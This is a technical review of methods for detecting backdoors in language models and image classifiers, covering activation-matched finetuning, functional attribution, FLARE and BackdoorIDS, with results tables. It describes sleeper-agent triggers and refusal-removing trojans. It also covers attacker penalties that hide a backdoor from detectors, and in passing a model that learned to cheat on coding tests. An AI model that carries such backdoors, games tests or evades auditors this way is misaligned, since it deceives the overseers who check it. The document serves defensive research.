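Haselhorst, Flek and Mai describe the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. The defender starts with a public model believed to be clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect, and about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Let s_l(x) be the suspect model's representation of the prompt x at layer l, and r_l(x) the second model's. Training leaves the suspect unchanged and adjusts the second model to minimise

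average over prompts x of Σ_l ‖r_l(x) − s_l(x)‖².

The resulting reference model imitates the suspect model's internal processing of ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the reference model is not trained to imitate the suspect's response to it. When a prompt contains the trigger, the suspect's representation should shift in a way that the reference model's does not.

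The defender scores a new prompt by the difference that remains after training. The Euclidean score sums the Euclidean distances between r_l(x) and s_l(x) over all layers, and the cosine score sums the cosine distances. Both scores use the representation of the prompt's last token, so neither model has to write an answer. For training, the researchers matched the representations of all tokens, which often worked better on new prompts. They also divided each layer's squared difference by the squared length of the suspect's vector, because vectors get longer at deeper layers and those layers would otherwise dominate the sum.

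### Triggers and near misses

Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models with 7 billion parameters or slightly more, four of which they trained themselves. For each model, they scored both prompts that contain the trigger and near misses, which resemble the trigger but should not activate the backdoor. In the Harry Potter backdoor, for example, the model responds with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a prompt expresses obsession with the books. An ordinary question about Harry Potter is a near miss. The table gives average z-scores relative to clean prompts.

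| Backdoor | Activated by | Trigger, cosine | Near miss, cosine | Trigger, Euclidean | Near miss, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 40.4 | 3.0 |
| Sexist-not-racist | Overt racism | 10.4 | 0.5 | 9.2 | 0.7 |
| Romantic exploitation | Acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| Communism / DOJ | A claimed US government job and a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
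| Sleeper agent | "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | 14.9 | 6.1 | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| BEEAR-5 | Two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 205.1 | 33.2 | 67.5 | 14.9 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 3 | A fixed string at the end of the prompt | 64.6 | 8.2 | 28.0 | 7.3 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 5 | A different fixed string | 95.1 | 5.9 | 34.4 | 5.6 |

Triggers scored well above near misses for every backdoor, but six of the eight sets of near misses also had average cosine z-scores above 3. These would be false alarms for a defender who filters incoming prompts, because near misses don't activate the backdoor, but they are useful clues for an auditor deciding whether to trust a model. For example, an auditor is much more likely to have a prompt about Harry Potter than one that expresses obsession with the books, and a high score on the Harry Potter prompt suggests where to look for the trigger.

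Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that the near misses score highly because the suspect model needs extra computation to recognise them and suppress the backdoor behaviour. But the near misses for the sexist-not-racist backdoor were indistinguishable from ordinary prompts.

A filter would also need a different threshold for each model, because the average near miss for BEEAR-5 scored 33.2, higher than the average trigger for four of the other backdoors. Even with the right threshold, it is unclear how well a filter would work, since the study gives averages and rankings but no false alarm or miss rates for single prompts. For the Communism / DOJ backdoor, near misses averaged 3.7 and triggers averaged 7.0, so the scores of individual prompts may well overlap.

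### Cosine against Euclidean scores

The cosine score gave a higher average z-score for the trigger in all eight models, most dramatically for Harry Potter (204 against 40). But these figures exaggerate its advantage. For two vectors of the same length L,

cosine distance = (Euclidean distance)² / (2L²).

Squaring the distances between models stretches large values, which can raise a triggered prompt's z-score without changing the order of the prompts. Suppose that at one layer, the Euclidean distance between the models averages 1 on clean prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and rises to 5 on a triggered prompt. The z-score is (5 − 1) / 0.1 = 40. After squaring, the clean prompts average about 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.2, and the triggered prompt is at 25, so its z-score is about 120.

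The cosine and Euclidean scores can rank prompts differently in practice, because the vectors differ somewhat in length and each score is a sum over many layers. The researchers compared the rankings using normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which equals 1 when the prompts most closely related to the backdoor all come first. The cosine score ranked prompts much better for the Harry Potter backdoor (0.78 against 0.48). The Euclidean score did better for five others, including SPY Lab Trojan 5 (0.91 against 0.80), and the two scores nearly tied on the remaining two. A defender who doesn't know the backdoor has little reason to prefer either score.

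### How many of 518 clean groups would stand out?

An auditor who has no triggers or near misses needs a broad collection of prompts to rank. The researchers had a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, write 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one theme, and used the same groups for every suspect. They scored each group by its average to reduce noise. If the ten scores varied independently, their average would vary about 3.2 (√10) times less than a single score. Prompts on one theme tend to vary together, so averaging reduces the noise by less than that.

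Ranking so many groups will produce some high scores by chance. The groups' scores were approximately normally distributed, so a clean group has a 0.135% chance of exceeding z = 3. If all 518 groups were clean, the expected number above that level would be

518 × 0.00135 = 0.7,

and the chance of at least one would be about 50%. The paper's figures mark the top 5% of groups, or z = 1.645, as the region of interest, but about 26 clean groups would lie there. To keep the chance of any false alarm among the 518 to 5%, the threshold would have to be about 3.7.

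By this standard, some of the results are strong. With the cosine score, the group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter reached a z-score of about 6. For the romantic backdoor, the group about the recent death of a parent reached 6.8. But the paper also highlights a group expressing obsession with other fictional franchises, at 2.7 in the main results, and about 1.6 clean groups would score at least that high by chance. (The appendices give this group 3.0 in one place and 5.0 in another.)

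For the Communism / DOJ backdoor, the paper concludes that the method recovered both halves of the trigger, the government job and the policy question. Its evidence is three groups with z-scores of 2.8, 3.0 and 3.1, but it would be unsurprising for one or two clean groups to score that high. The ranking as a whole supports a weaker conclusion, that the twelve groups related to this backdoor ranked much higher together than they would in random orderings, with an nDCG of 0.62 compared with an average of 0.31.

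### Groups placed near a trigger

Claude wrote the prompts without information about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few themes near the triggers by hand, choosing ones they would expect in any large collection of prompts. That expectation seems reasonable for Harry Potter, but less so for the group of prompts that came close to the BEEAR-5 trigger, which ask for forbidden information in an archaic voice. The results show that a group near the trigger often ranks highly if the collection contains one, but not how often an ordinary collection would contain one.

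The same language model also rated how closely each group related to each backdoor. nDCG depends on those ratings, but Haselhorst and colleagues did not check them against human ratings. They suggest a cleaner test with a large general collection of prompts and separate ratings for every backdoor, but they considered this too expensive.

Some triggers resemble no ordinary prompt, so an auditor cannot find them by looking for similar prompts. The backdoors in the SPY Lab models, for example, respond only to an arbitrary string that the models memorised. The highest-scoring groups of prompts for these models were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and other dangerous activities. An auditor could infer from these groups that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but could not identify the string.

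Unusual prompts can score highly even when they are unrelated to a backdoor. In one test, the researchers had the Harry Potter model generate 512 texts from an empty prompt and scored each one. The only text about the books ranked second, with a Euclidean z-score of 7.4. The top-ranked text was the number 13427, and the third was a piece of arithmetic. The reference model had learned to imitate the suspect model only on prompts like those in WildChat, so a bare number could cause a large difference between the two.

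### Clean controls

The researchers scored each suspect's ranking against the ratings for every other suspect's hidden behaviour, to check that the hand-picked groups did not score highly on every model. This comparison also covered models with other hidden behaviours, such as deliberately poor performance on multiple-choice questions. Each suspect's ranking placed its own related groups significantly above chance. With another suspect's ratings, most results were below the average for random orderings. The main exceptions were models whose backdoors all involved harmful requests, and a few other exceptions had no clear explanation.

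This rules out a general bias in the prompts, but not false alarms caused by harmless fine-tuning. The researchers later tested the method on one model they had fine-tuned in the same way without a backdoor. The four highest groups had no common theme, and their z-scores were about what one would expect from the top four of more than 500 groups. When they trained a second reference model on different ordinary prompts, three of the four scores fell substantially. Repeating the reference training is therefore a useful check, although a difference that remains may still come from harmless fine-tuning.

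A stricter control would be a clean model fine-tuned on the same prompts as the backdoored model, but with normal answers to all of them. The Harry Potter model was fine-tuned on many prompts about the books, including near misses with normal answers. A clean model fine-tuned on those prompts might also differ from its reference on that topic. Without this control, one can't tell how much of the high near-miss score comes from the backdoor. The researchers raise a similar doubt about a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Prompts that described automated grading had by far the highest score, 8.9, but nearly all of the model's later training had involved grading.

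Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained controls of this kind for several other methods that compare a suspect model with its base model. These methods turn differences in weights, representations or outputs into a ranked list of words that should reveal what the backdoor does. Each control was trained on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. For a backdoor that made the model talk about whales, for example, the best method ranked a whale-related word first, while no method ranked such words highly for the control.

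The control showed that an apparent detection of another backdoor was mistaken. This backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained "BadMagic". In a version trained with LoRA, a technique that adjusts a small number of added weights, the best method ranked a word associated with refusals first. Such words ranked just as highly in the control. Both models had learned from examples of refusals, so the method had detected that training rather than the backdoor.

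Searching for the trigger itself had the same problem. One method used by Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked "BadMagic" first in the vocabulary, but it also ranked the word highly for the control model. Fine-tuning had made both models respond internally to "BadMagic", but only one changed its answer. The researchers therefore recommend adding each candidate trigger to clean prompts and checking whether the suspect model's answers change in a way that the base model's do not.

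### Choosing the reference model

The results get worse when the reference model comes from another family. Haselhorst and colleagues used Llama 3.1 to check two backdoored versions of Qwen2.5. Llama's vectors have 4,096 numbers and Qwen's have 3,584, so they trained an extra layer to convert one into the other and compared the models at a single depth. For the sexist-not-racist backdoor, the trigger's average cosine z-score fell from 10.4 to 3.0, and its Euclidean z-score from 9.2 to 3.4. The triggers still stood out from their near misses, but groups of related prompts were much harder to pick out of the 518 prompts.

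A reference model from the same family can also give misleading results. For the SPY Lab models, the researchers used Llama 2's official chat version as the reference. It shares a base model with the suspects but had separate safety training, so it and a suspect model may handle dangerous requests differently even if nobody has tampered with either. The researchers argue that the differences were too concentrated on harmful requests to be ordinary variation, but they have no formal test for this.

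They got a better control by comparing the chat version of Qwen2.5 with a reference model trained from its base version. The group of topics politically sensitive in China scored highest of all 518. When they repeated the procedure with the base and chat versions of Llama 2, the same group scored below average. The difference was therefore specific to Qwen's later training, though the comparison can't show whether anyone intended it.

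Conversely, the detector misses a backdoor if the reference model has the same one as the suspect model, perhaps because both inherited it from a common base. The two models then respond to the trigger alike, leaving no difference to detect. The defender also has to fine-tune a full reference model for every suspect model. The tests covered only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### An attacker who knows the method

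An attacker could try to keep the backdoored model close to the original. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to the Harry Potter model's training:

λ × average of Σ_l ‖s_l(x) − a_l(x)‖²,

where a_l(x) is the clean starting model's representation and the average covers near misses, with or without ordinary prompts. Without the penalty, the backdoor always worked, and the group about Harry Potter ranked first among the 518. With λ = 10 on both kinds of prompt, the group fell to 31st place, but the backdoor worked only 48% of the time and also activated on 8% of prompts without the trigger. With λ = 50, the group fell to 86th and the backdoor worked 13% of the time.

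The researchers conclude that hiding the difference damages the backdoor. Their evidence covers only one backdoor, and they did not test penalties weaker than λ = 10, which might damage it less. A 48% success rate may also be enough for an attacker. If attempts succeed independently, three tries give an 86% chance that at least one works.

Petrowitsch and colleagues found an easier way to evade a different comparison of representations. This comparison averages the difference between the suspect model's representations and its base model's over the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, then converts the average into a ranked list of words. For a model that mentioned whales when prompted about classical music, a whale-related word ranked 61st out of 72,558. They then trained a version with a penalty for giving whale-related words more than a tiny probability on prompts without the trigger.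 The highest-ranked whale-related word fell to 2,012th, while the backdoor still worked on 80% of prompts about classical music, compared with 79% before.

That method can find a backdoor only if the backdoor leaves a trace on ordinary text. Activation-matched finetuning trains the reference model to copy such traces and relies instead on differences at or near the trigger. The same penalty might therefore not prevent it from finding a backdoor, but neither study tested this.

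## Triggers that cause little shift, and signals other than distance

A backdoor that moves triggered inputs all the way into the clean cluster of the target class can work without leaving a gap for a detector to measure. The gap tends to shrink when the label depends on the rest of the input as well as the trigger. An attacker who knows which detector the defender uses can also reduce the shift deliberately.

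### Why some triggers leave little trace

In the dynamic attack that Ma and colleagues studied, an image's own trigger worked 99.4% of the time on CIFAR-10, but the network still correctly classified 88.6% of images that carried a trigger made for a different image, so it can't rely on one fixed pattern. If the shifts these triggers cause point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out in the average. A detector that examines inputs one at a time, as Beatrix does, is then more likely to catch the attack than one that compares means. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) likewise describes class-wide triggers as easier to detect across many inputs than triggers specific to one input.

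Tang and colleagues designed SCAn to catch source-specific triggers, which dominate the representation less than triggers that work on any class, because the network also uses the rest of the image. In one GTSRB network, a source-specific trigger worked on 97% of images from its source class but only 12.1% of images from other classes.

Backdoors with many targets weaken the link between trigger and label further. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts each label to the next one, so the network labels a triggered aeroplane as a car and a triggered car as a bird. The trigger alone doesn't determine the label, so the network has to recognise the original object to give the wrong label. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) found in *FLARE* that networks learn these backdoors more slowly than those with one target, as they do with untargeted attacks, in which poisoned examples get random labels.

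The table shows how well activation clustering and FLARE, the paper's own method, found poisoned images in CIFAR-10 when 10% of the training set was poisoned. WaNet's trigger slightly warps the whole image.

| Attack | Clustering, poison caught | Clustering, false alarms | FLARE, poison caught | FLARE, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 99.54% | 0.00% | 100.00% | 0.00% |
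| BadNets, all-to-all | 0.04% | 10.02% | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| BadNets, untargeted | 0.66% | 9.94% | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| WaNet, one target | 90.36% | 0.00% | 98.14% | 0.00% |
| WaNet, all-to-all | 0.00% | 9.96% | 95.76% | 0.00% |
| WaNet, untargeted | 0.30% | 9.90% | 80.52% | 0.10% |

Clustering may have failed because it separated the clean and poisoned images in one class, then discarded the clean ones. It flagged about 4,500 images, roughly the number of clean images in one class. These included almost none of the poisoned images, whereas a random 10% of all images would have included about 10% of them. When the network was retrained without the flagged images, its accuracy on clean images fell from 92.74% to 82.78% in the BadNets all-to-all test, about the drop expected from losing one of its ten classes.

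### Separation that appears early and fades

Hou and colleagues also compared layers by plotting the representations of 2,000 random training images, a tenth of them poisoned, at several depths of an 18-layer network. In the all-to-all BadNets attack, the poisoned images were visibly separate at layers 6 and 10 but much less so at deeper layers. In the all-to-all WaNet attack, there was no clear separation at most layers. (The plots are only a rough guide because they use t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and can distort distances.) Le and colleagues describe a similar pattern in attacks that defeat TED, in which triggered inputs move away from the clean data and later rejoin it.

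FLARE therefore uses every hidden layer. From each channel it takes the value that is least probable given the channel's usual mean and variance, and it joins these values into one long vector per image. It then reduces the number of dimensions and divides the whole training set into two clusters, ignoring labels. Clean images of different classes would normally form separate clusters, so FLARE drops the last layers one by one until the larger cluster is stable. It flags whichever of the two clusters has the greater stability,

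stability = λ_end − λ_start,

where λ_start is the density at which the cluster first appears and λ_end the density at which it breaks up. Poisoned images share the trigger's features, so they should stay together over a wider range.

This comparison always selects one of the two clusters, even in clean data. FLARE flagged only 0.01% of a clean CIFAR-10 training set but 2.89% of a clean Tiny ImageNet set. In the all-to-all BadNets test, raising the stability threshold for dropping layers from 0.02 to 0.05 increased the false alarm rate from zero to 41%.

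A trigger can also cause a shift in a direction that the detector doesn't measure. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced a backdoor that makes a model continue an English prompt in French. Through the middle layers, the trigger's signal travelled at right angles to the direction that normally separates languages. The backdoor needed the signal at each of these layers, but simple classifiers trained to identify the language from the model's representation still labelled the text English. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which studies the same family of models, reports success rates of up to 99% for these triggers. A detector that measures distance across all directions might still find the signal.

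### Functional attribution: do the losses move together?

Keenan and colleagues use the model's loss (its error) instead of its representations. They repeatedly perturb the model's weights slightly and record the loss on each new input and on a set of trusted inputs. If the model uses the same internal mechanism for a new input as for the trusted ones, a perturbation that damages this mechanism should raise the loss on all of them.

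Each perturbation starts from the last one. It adds random noise to the weights, nudges them towards a lower loss on clean data and pulls them back towards their trained values. The defender does not know the correct label of a new input x, so its loss measures how far the perturbed model departs from the original model's own prediction. The score is

score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of corr(loss on z, loss on x),

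with the correlation taken over all the perturbed models. A low score is suspicious.

Suppose four perturbations give losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on a trusted aeroplane image. A clean test image of an aeroplane has losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, which have a correlation of 0.99 with the trusted image's losses. An image of a ship with a trigger, which the network classifies as an aeroplane, has losses of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, which have a correlation of zero with the trusted image's losses.

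For image classifiers, averaging the correlations within each class and keeping the highest average often works better, since a clean image of an aeroplane need only resemble other images of aeroplanes. Another version replaces the correlation with a measure that also penalises differences in the mean and variance of the losses, because triggered inputs tend to have larger losses when the weights change.

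### Why a hidden mechanism should correlate weakly

A network might have one weight that helps it recognise wings and another that responds only to the trigger. Random changes to the first affect the loss on clean aeroplanes, and random changes to the second affect the loss on triggered images. If the changes are independent, the two losses also vary independently.

In a real network, every mechanism involves many weights. For small perturbations, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

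gᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹h,

where g and h are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights. H describes how sharply the loss on trusted data curves in each direction, and β and γ control the size of the perturbations. A backdoor that leaves clean accuracy intact should lie mostly in flat directions, where the weights can change without affecting the trusted loss. Clean inputs depend mostly on sharp directions. If the two sets of directions did not overlap at all, the covariance would be zero.

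They do overlap in practice. Keenan and colleagues checked this in a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate H exactly. Ninety percent of the squared length of clean gradients lay in 208 directions, while triggered gradients needed 1,605. The condition for detection is

R²A > 1,

where R compares the trusted gradients' overlap with clean gradients to their overlap with triggered ones, and A measures how much more weight triggered gradients have in flat directions. R²A was 1.15, so this network met the condition, though not by much. The derivation also assumes that H is invertible, which is not true of real networks, and the researchers offer it as intuition.

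### How well it works

The image tests used 25 combinations of attack and data set from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The measure was the defence effectiveness rating,

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2,

with either fall counted as zero if it is negative. A defence that changes nothing gets 0.5. Functional attribution averaged 0.93 in its best version and 0.91 and 0.89 in the other two, while the next best method, STRIP, averaged 0.83. On one Tiny ImageNet attack, however, two of the three versions got exactly 0.5. A variant that compares all the test inputs with one another as well averaged 0.97, but it can't judge an input on arrival.

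A reader can't tell a detector's false alarm rate from its rating. A detector gets 0.93 if it stops an attack completely but lowers clean accuracy by 14 points, and also if it leaves clean accuracy unchanged but lets 14% of attacks through. The researchers also chose each inference-time detector's threshold to maximise its rating, which a defender without triggered inputs cannot do.

The language model tests included Mahalanobis distance and TED, which the BackdoorBench comparisons left out. The table gives AUROC only for inputs where the model behaved as intended, so it excludes prompts whose trigger failed.

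| Backdoor and model | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag in the prompt, Gemma 2B | 1,024 | 77.9% | 83.4% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| Tag in the prompt, Gemma 2B | 4,096 | 94.3% | 95.3% | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| Tag in the prompt, Llama 8B | 4,096 | 97.3% | 97.4% | 83.0% | 99.2% |
| User is a software engineer, Gemma 2B | 16,384 | 55.4% | 58.1% | 76.1% | 98.2% |
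| Tag, trained to evade Mahalanobis distance, Gemma 2B | 16,384 | 66.0% | 85.3% | 91.0% | 100.0% |

The software engineer result is the most impressive, because Mahalanobis distance is close to chance there. The perfect score in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attack targeted Mahalanobis distance. The score doesn't show how well functional attribution would detect an attack designed to evade it.

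Unusual clean inputs also correlate weakly with trusted ones. In a separate test on a clean CIFAR-10 network, an adapted score distinguished ordinary images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 86.5% when the unfamiliar images resembled CIFAR-10 and 90.4% when they were very different. Nearest-neighbour distance reached 90.6% and 93.0%, respectively. A defender who switches from distance to functional attribution should therefore still expect false alarms on new kinds of data.

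With only 50 trusted images, the method reached an AUROC of 98.8% in one CIFAR-10 test, although it also used a separate set of clean images, normally 2,500, to guide the perturbations. The class-based score's AUROC fell from 99.7% to 87.8% when 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, but trusted images with a different trigger did not lower it.

The main practical obstacle is computing time. With 1,000 perturbations, Keenan and colleagues needed about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 for Llama on one high-end graphics processor, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the detectors that use Gemma's representations. At 12 seconds per prompt, a service with 100,000 Gemma prompts a day would need 14 such processors just for detection. Each image took 0.12 seconds, or about 0.015 seconds with 250 perturbations, which worked nearly as well.

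### BackdoorIDS: each image as its own baseline

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares each image only with masked copies of itself. It protects image encoders, which output embeddings for other systems to use, and needs no trusted data. It tracks how the final embedding changes as the image is masked, whereas DUP's layer-transition score follows a single input through the layers.

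The detector divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid and masks the squares one at a time in random order until three quarters are hidden, computing an embedding at each step. An active trigger dominates the embedding, so hiding other parts of the image has little effect. Once the mask covers enough of the trigger, the backdoor switches off and the embedding changes abruptly. The embedding of a clean image should change more gradually.

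To recognise a jump, BackdoorIDS calculates the average cosine distance P̄ between the first five embeddings and sets

radius = s × P̄.

The clustering method DBSCAN then groups embeddings linked by a chain of neighbours, each within this radius of the next. More than one group raises an alarm. The multiplier s is 5 for small networks and 50 for large pretrained ones.

For example, suppose the first five embeddings of a clean image are 0.02 apart on average. With s = 5, the radius is 0.10, and if later steps move the embedding by about 0.03 each, all the embeddings form one group. For a triggered image, the first five might be only 0.002 apart, which gives a radius of 0.01. A jump of 0.3 then splits the sequence into two groups.

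Across five attacks, BackdoorIDS caught 83% to 97% of triggered images, but it also flagged 17% to 28% of clean ones. Two rival detectors had similar false alarm rates and mostly caught far fewer triggers. In the attack with the lowest detection rate, the backdoor worked on only 49% of the triggered images that BackdoorIDS missed, compared with 90% of those it caught, so some of the misses were harmless.

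The detector would raise at least 17,000 false alarms on 100,000 clean images. Huang and colleagues consider losing these images acceptable for the sake of security, but for most services it would not be. On one version of CLIP, a coarser 8 × 8 grid cut the false alarm rate from 25.8% to 6.7%, but it also lowered detection from 95.8% to 86.4%. Strong image compression made detection fail completely on the same model. The detector took about 0.2 seconds per image on CLIP and 3.2 seconds on LLaVA, a larger model that answers questions about pictures.

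### Where each method would raise false alarms

Functional attribution should accept the clean speed-limit sign photographed at night if the network recognises night signs by the same features as daytime ones. If the network uses other features, the sign's score will probably be low even when the trusted set includes night signs, because night signs make up only a small part of the class average.

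BackdoorIDS uses no reference set, so it can't be misled by one that lacks night signs. But a small bright sign against a black background could behave much like a trigger, since hiding the sign would change the embedding far more than hiding the background. FLARE looks for a compact group, so a single odd photograph affects it less than hundreds of near-identical ones, such as the birthday cakes in CC3M. It also needs the poisoned samples in the training set to form a cluster, and its tests used poisoning rates of at least 2%.

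Keenan and colleagues suggest using a low-compute distance detector with a low threshold to select suspicious inputs for functional attribution. *IDEA*, the detector for agents that click on a screen, already works in two stages. About 5% of clean screens exceeded its first threshold, on Mahalanobis distance. With an overall target of 1% false alarms, Kou and colleagues found that the second stage flagged 12.5% to 16.5% of those screens and at least 91% of the triggered screens that reached it. But the second stage can't catch triggered inputs that the first accepts. Mahalanobis distance barely detects the software engineer trigger, so the first stage would have to pass on nearly every input for the second to catch it.

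Neither of the newer signals has been shown to detect backdoors with many targets. Every BackdoorBench attack in the functional attribution tests had a single target, as did every attack in the BackdoorIDS tests. Hou and colleagues found that in all-to-all attacks the network's decision depended on the object as well as the trigger, and that disturbing a triggered image changed the prediction about as easily as disturbing a clean one. BackdoorIDS relies on a difference between the two, so it would probably miss many of these triggers.
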